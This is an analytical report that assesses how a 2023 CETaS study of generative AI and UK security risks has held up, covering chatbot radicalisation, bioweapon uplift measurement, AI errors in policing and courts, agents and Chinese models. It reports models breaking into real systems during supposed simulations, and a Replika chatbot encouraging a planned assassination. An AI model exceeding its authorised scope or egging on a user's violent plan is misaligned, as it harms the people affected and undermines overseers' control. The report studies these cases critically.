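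The CETaS assessment also describes a case that does not fit easily with its argument. In October 2023 a court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for treason. He had broken into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Before the break-in he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created in the Replika app. Many of the messages were romantic or sexual, and when Chail wrote about his plan, the chatbot's replies encouraged him.

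No group recruited Chail through the app. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that Replika tends to accentuate negative feelings its users already have, which suggests that the chatbot acted more like an agreeable friend than a recruiter. But if radicalisation usually starts with a trusted contact, such a friend matters a good deal, and a man who sends 5,000 messages to a chatbot probably trusts it. A single case can't show how often this happens. As the authors pointed out, researchers have little data because very few people become radicalised.

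Lack of empathy, one of the CETaS assessment's reasons for thinking that machines would struggle to radicalise people, no longer looks like a safe assumption. In the Save the Children experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic than the professional fundraisers and more enjoyable to talk to. Those were typed conversations of about ten minutes between strangers, whereas contact with a recruiter can last months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, but their experiments did not test this.

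By December 2026 the AI Security Institute was citing a United Nations report on extremist groups that used AI to scale up recruitment. That goes beyond glorification, although more recruitment material does not necessarily mean more recruits. In 2023 CETaS asked the Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing to commission research on how terrorists used generative AI. In February 2026 CETaS researchers still listed terrorists' use of chatbots in planning attacks as a subject for future work, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

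The projection that AI would not soon replace the human element has been at best partly correct, if it is read as a forecast about the next few years. The early use of AI for propaganda supports the distinction between glorifying and recruiting, but the expected gap in social skill between AI and people has narrowed or closed, at least in short conversations.

### Biological and chemical weapons

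The CETaS assessment named two barriers to making such weapons. A person with little training may not know what to ask a model or whether its answer is right. Working with a pathogen also takes specialised, hands-on skill that a written answer does not supply.

The CETaS assessment took the opposing evidence seriously. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got candidate pathogens and practical advice. The researchers who ran it thought language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. But the exercise did not test whether the students could have carried out any of the advice in a laboratory.

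Not knowing what to ask looks like a weaker barrier than not being able to check the answers. The llm_osint program in CETaS's own trial was already writing its own follow-up questions in 2023, and a model that does this can make up for some of its user's ignorance. But a beginner cannot tell a confident mistake from good advice. Hands-on skill matters much less if a machine does the handling, and CETaS was worried about laboratories that let models control equipment over the internet. One interviewee also expected automation to make weapons facilities smaller and harder to tell apart from commercial ones.

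To find out whether the barriers hold, researchers need to measure a model's uplift over the tools that people already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If 10% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 15% complete it with a model, *U* is 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to compare at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

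If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small study, the warning could easily be false. If 2% of novices would succeed unaided, a group of 30 would contain no successes more than half the time, and a single chance success in the AI group would then trigger the warning. Larger groups reduce this problem, and Vaccaro and colleagues ask for them.

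A harder problem is that researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and show that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of an adequate standard, that a substitute task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A task could meet that standard and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty when judging whether a novice could start an epidemic.

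Their review of studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, found missing comparison groups, samples that were too small and methods that were too different to compare. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model, seldom includes a comparison group that uses ordinary web search. Google had asked experts to judge its models' answers to 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This tests the model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use it.

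The CETaS projection is specific enough to test because it specifies who will struggle and with what. But the studies in that review are too weak to show whether the projection is right. A trial that finds no uplift may have been too small to detect it, and a chatbot's correct answers do not show that a novice could act on them.

### Where the barriers might give way

In July 2024, three of the original authors and a new colleague, Tvesha Sippy, published *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), which tried to set out what would change their assessment. Drawing on government practitioners and earlier research, the paper identified "inflection points" at which generative AI could sharply increase the risk from malicious code, radicalisation, and weapons and attack planning. The barriers argument is easier to test with a list of developments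 to watch for, although these are still forecasts of changes in risk and not of particular attacks.

CREST's summary of the CETaS assessment lists signs of rising risk in three areas. For malicious code, the risk would jump if AI systems could write sophisticated malware on their own or work together in teams. For radicalisation, the signs were greater social awareness and persuasiveness, and a better ability to look up outside material and tailor a message to its reader. For weapons, they were models that adapted to their circumstances, worked with specialised AI tools, or connected to automated targeting systems.

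By late 2026 models had clearly become more persuasive, and AISI's tests had shown them breaking into well-defended networks without human help. By the 2024 paper's reasoning, harm would not follow automatically, because it also depended on whether malicious groups were ready to adopt the technology. Hacking attacks showed little sign of rising for a long time, then rose markedly within one autumn. The quiet elections of 2024 are therefore weaker evidence about later elections than they first appear, because a barrier that depends partly on attackers' habits can fail some time after the technology becomes available.

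## The view that accidents matter more than attackers: careless adoption, autonomous agents and public trust

Many of the people whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed thought that unintended harms were more of a threat than hostile states and lone attackers. For example, a careless employee might copy a chatbot's false statement into an official document. This takes no motive, and it doesn't require the followers a propagandist needs or the laboratory a poisoner needs.

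The case for this view starts with the number of users. Security agencies developed when few people had the most powerful technology, so they watched for the few who wanted to do harm with it, but almost anyone can use generative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people use it at work and one in a thousand lets a serious error through each year. That would make 10,000 serious errors a year, and 500 criminals would each have to commit 20 crimes to match that number.

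Haste makes such errors more likely. Interviewees worried that fear of missing out would lead managers to adopt AI before anyone had checked it, and that having AI's help would lead amateurs to take on work they did not understand. Janjeva and colleagues gave the example of mushroom-foraging books, probably written by ChatGPT and sold on Amazon as human work, which confused deadly species with safe ones.

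People are also poor at catching the errors. Research cited in the assessment found that readers mistake a model's eloquence for competence and become reluctant to challenge it, and that users change their decisions to match an AI system's recommendations. A person checking the output may therefore add little protection.

The main objection to this view is that an organisation can correct a mistake once it discovers it, but attackers adapt and will reuse a weakness they find. The two kinds of harm also overlap, because workers who share sensitive data without meaning any harm give thieves more to steal. In 2023 Samsung employees pasted confidential company data into ChatGPT, and one study estimated that up to 11% of what workers pasted into it was sensitive.

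### The Horizon comparison

The CETaS assessment used the Post Office scandal to show where blind faith in a computer can lead. Over 14 years the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches, mainly on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that showed money missing from their tills. Some went bankrupt or were imprisoned. The assessment mentioned at least one suicide. In July 2025 the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

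The comparison with Horizon understates the problem in one respect, because an LLM's errors are harder to trace. Horizon was conventional accounting software with bugs, not AI, and an engineer who knows the inputs to such a program can usually reproduce a fault and find its cause. An LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so its faults are harder to reproduce.

The comparison with the Post Office scandal also overstates how much of the harm was accidental. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, yet the prosecutions continued. Janjeva and colleagues themselves pointed to the fear of reputational damage. The scandal is good evidence that an institution may defend a computer's output long after having reason to doubt it, but we can learn little from it about how often new software will fail.

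### Police and courts

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, recommended that Aston Villa sell no tickets to supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match in November. West Midlands Police had told the group it preferred this option. After public criticism, the group asked the force for a written report so that it could reconsider on 24 October. The report cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place.

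The match came from a search someone in the force had made with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. A member of the force described the result to inspectors as "an AI hallucination".

Several people missed the false match. Some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. The force's most senior leaders approved the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of the Maccabi fans, and an invented fixture that seemed to support it was unlikely to arouse suspicion.

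The leadership of West Midlands Police also did not know what its staff were using. According to the Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the force was considering AI at the time but had not authorised it. For months it blamed "social media scraping" or mistakes in online searches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs "We do not use AI". He stepped down in January 2026, the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reported. The case fits CETaS's 2023 warning that public bodies would develop a "behind-closed-doors culture" without clear leadership on where to use AI.

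It is less clear how much the AI error mattered. The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and the others could have been human errors. For instance, the force wrote that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. The report also came eight days after the group's first decision, so the false match can't have caused that decision.

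The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes a larger role for AI. MPs saw confidential evidence that some key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated these claims to the advisory group and to Parliament. If the officers had them before 16 October, AI may have contributed to the original ban.

In August 2026 the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation had not yet reached any findings.

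The courts had met the same problem earlier. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The client had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on this research without checking it. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister put five invented cases into a housing claim, and the solicitors she worked with passed them on. She denied using AI to write the claim, but the judges thought she had either used it or included the false citations deliberately.

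Haringey council's lawyers discovered the problem when they could not find the cases. Litigation gives each side a reason to check the other's sources. The safety advisory group had no such opponent, and the false match came to light only because the ban had become a national controversy. In public services, it is probably more common for nobody to have a motive to look for errors.

Careless adoption has caused harmful errors in public services, as the 2023 CETaS assessment projected. In both the police and the court cases, people skipped existing checks.

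### Critical infrastructure and code

Interviewees were wary of generative AI in critical infrastructure because safety-critical systems need more reliability than the models offered. They thought the engineers who ran such systems were cautious by nature, but were less sure about senior officials looking for savings. Janjeva and colleagues also noted that even if AI stays out of a power station's controls, a supplier may use it to draft a design document or an email, and an error there could affect the station in a way that investigators would struggle to trace.

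The assessment's concern about software was that companies would use AI-written code as a reason to cut staff. Code quality would then decline, flaws would spread to the products that depended on the code, and managers would understand less and less of what they were selling. The assessment still recommended that the government encourage experienced developers to experiment with AI-written code, provided that they validated the results, and that it train less experienced users in the code's limits.

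In October 2023, the UK government had made a related forecast that risks to physical security would probably rise as generative AI was built into more physical systems, including infrastructure. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of AI-written code, or a generative model in a control system, causing a serious failure of British infrastructure.

It is unclear whether a run of outages in November 2026 was such a case. Within a week, faults hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network failure grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

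The link to AI was indirect. AI had helped to find large numbers of software flaws, and organisations were hurrying to patch them before attackers could exploit them. A hurried patch can break a working system, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the security agency's outage. Nobody intended the disruption, so it was an accident in the CETaS sense, but the hurry came from fear of attackers. CETaS had imagined people trusting AI too much, whereas these organisations were responding to flaws that AI had correctly found.

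The assessment's projection that code would deteriorate "over time" is too vague to score, because it gave no period or measure. Companies also seldom publish enough about a failure to show whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. The lack of a known British disaster is mildly reassuring, but no public body seems to have been looking for the slower damage that CETaS described.

### Agents

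Janjeva and colleagues wrote that the autonomous agents of 2023 struggled with the context of a problem and had no real grasp of consequences. They thought rules about handling information would not make up for this lack of common sense. They drew on the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of the top security risks in LLM applications, which attributes harmful actions by such software to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an agent that only needs to read a mailbox should not be able to delete messages.

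The assessment therefore recommended that, for agents used in national security, a person should be able to approve or stop an agent's actions, the system should record each action and decision, and its developers should write down the worst it could do. It also recommended "red lines" around decisions that require perfect trust, such as nuclear command and control. For intelligence work, it endorsed advice from GCHQ's chief data scientist and a co-author to treat an LLM as an "extremely junior analyst", whose work a more experienced colleague must check before it goes any further.

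Agents have become much more capable since then. By late 2026 they often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AISI had seen models break through a well-defended test network without help. The British government was also moving from chatbots towards agents. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build a pilot assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK, to guide jobseekers through public services. This is far from the highest-stakes security work. Outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence agencies still consider LLMs too unreliable for that work, because the agencies keep most of what they do with agents secret.

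AI models have become more capable, but the problem with context remains. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were meant to be simulations.

The intrusions were accidental in that nobody at Anthropic wanted them and they depended on a mistake in how the tests were set up. But "accident" usually suggests a tool that failed, and these models competently carried out the task they were given, on real systems and despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic judged the behaviour to be misaligned, meaning that it was not what the developers wanted. The CETaS assessment had warned of "unpredictable or misaligned outcomes" from agents, but its two categories, malicious and incidental, were based on what people intend, so there is no separate category for a system that pursues a harmful course no person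 chose.

The Birmingham case suggests that the CETaS advice on keeping records might help more than its advice on human approval. Approval did not work there because the senior officers who approved the report checked it no better than the person who compiled it. It will probably help even less with an agent that takes thousands of steps, since a person asked to confirm each one will soon stop reading. Janjeva and colleagues recommended storing prompts and outputs so that organisations could reproduce and audit failures. With such a log, West Midlands Police could have quickly established where the West Ham match came from.

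The projections about agents were partly correct. Agents later caused harm by misjudging their circumstances, as the assessment warned they might. It also projected that agents would be better at assisting with work than directing it in the short to medium term, but on many technical tasks they overcame that limit within three years.

### Trust in institutions and the spread of Chinese models

Janjeva and colleagues feared that many small errors and injustices would together make the public lose trust in AI and in the organisations that used it. One interviewee said that "just a couple of examples of things going wrong" would shape attitudes to the police and the courts, and Britain has since had one such example in each.

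Trust in government was already very low. In the 2023 British Social Attitudes survey, 45% of people said they almost never trusted governments of any party to put the country's needs above their own party's, up 22 points from 2020. Most of this fall in trust came before public bodies used generative AI on any scale, so AI can hardly have caused it. A further fall would be hard to separate from the effects of whatever was already driving trust down.

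Surveys about AI itself show growing demand for rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute found in late 2024 that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. But people can want stricter laws without having lost faith in the police or the courts. The projection about trust is too vague to score, because the assessment specified neither the size of the change nor a way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

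Its other societal concern was that generative AI would spread technology built to authoritarian standards, especially from China. A government interviewee described a Chinese photo-to-cartoon app that became popular in Latin America but made severe errors with the faces of people of colour because its training data was biased.

Interviewees disagreed about how competitive Chinese models were. One put them about a year behind and thought China could well catch up. Another said they were not comparable with American or British models, and warned that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling.

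The first was more accurate. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese, and they trailed the leading American models by months. They are cheap and adaptable, so a British firm can build a product on one without its customers knowing. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. The centre's mandate includes defending American leadership in AI, but the direction of the result is unsurprising because Chinese law requires public chatbots to respect official limits on political speech.

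Many people can use a model without accepting its politics. Much of the use is for programming, where Beijing's view of Taiwan seldom comes up. Open weights also let others retrain a model, and in early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had altered to answer questions censored in China. This projection is partly borne out. Chinese models have spread widely, but there is little evidence yet of how they have affected anyone's values.

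### Counting accidents and attacks

The interviewees compared accidents with attacks, but the evidence on each comes from very different sources. Banks record fraud losses, and the NCSC looks for hackers every day. No equivalent body collects mistakes made with AI across British workplaces, and an employee who notices one has good reason to correct it quietly. The false football match became public after an official inspection and a parliamentary inquiry, which few errors will attract.

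Some cases could also be either carelessness or a crime, depending on what the people involved knew and meant. In June 2026 Derbyshire police began a criminal investigation into an officer who had allegedly used AI to create evidence in several cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* reported in October that the IOPC was investigating a senior detective in the same force over the use of Copilot in criminal cases.

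The view that accidents matter more than attackers is too vague to score as a ranking of the two kinds of harm. Even with better records, it would be hard to compare a fraud victim's losses with a community's lost confidence in its police. The UK government and the CETaS interviewee who feared accidents most could also both be right, because the government put digital threats first only for the period to 2025, while the interviewee was talking about the long run.

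Official figures on accidents can also mislead, because they can omit misuse that an organisation has not recognised. Dorset Police said that no officers or staff had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI between January 2023 and May 2026. West Midlands Police would presumably have also reported none in December 2025, when its chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI.
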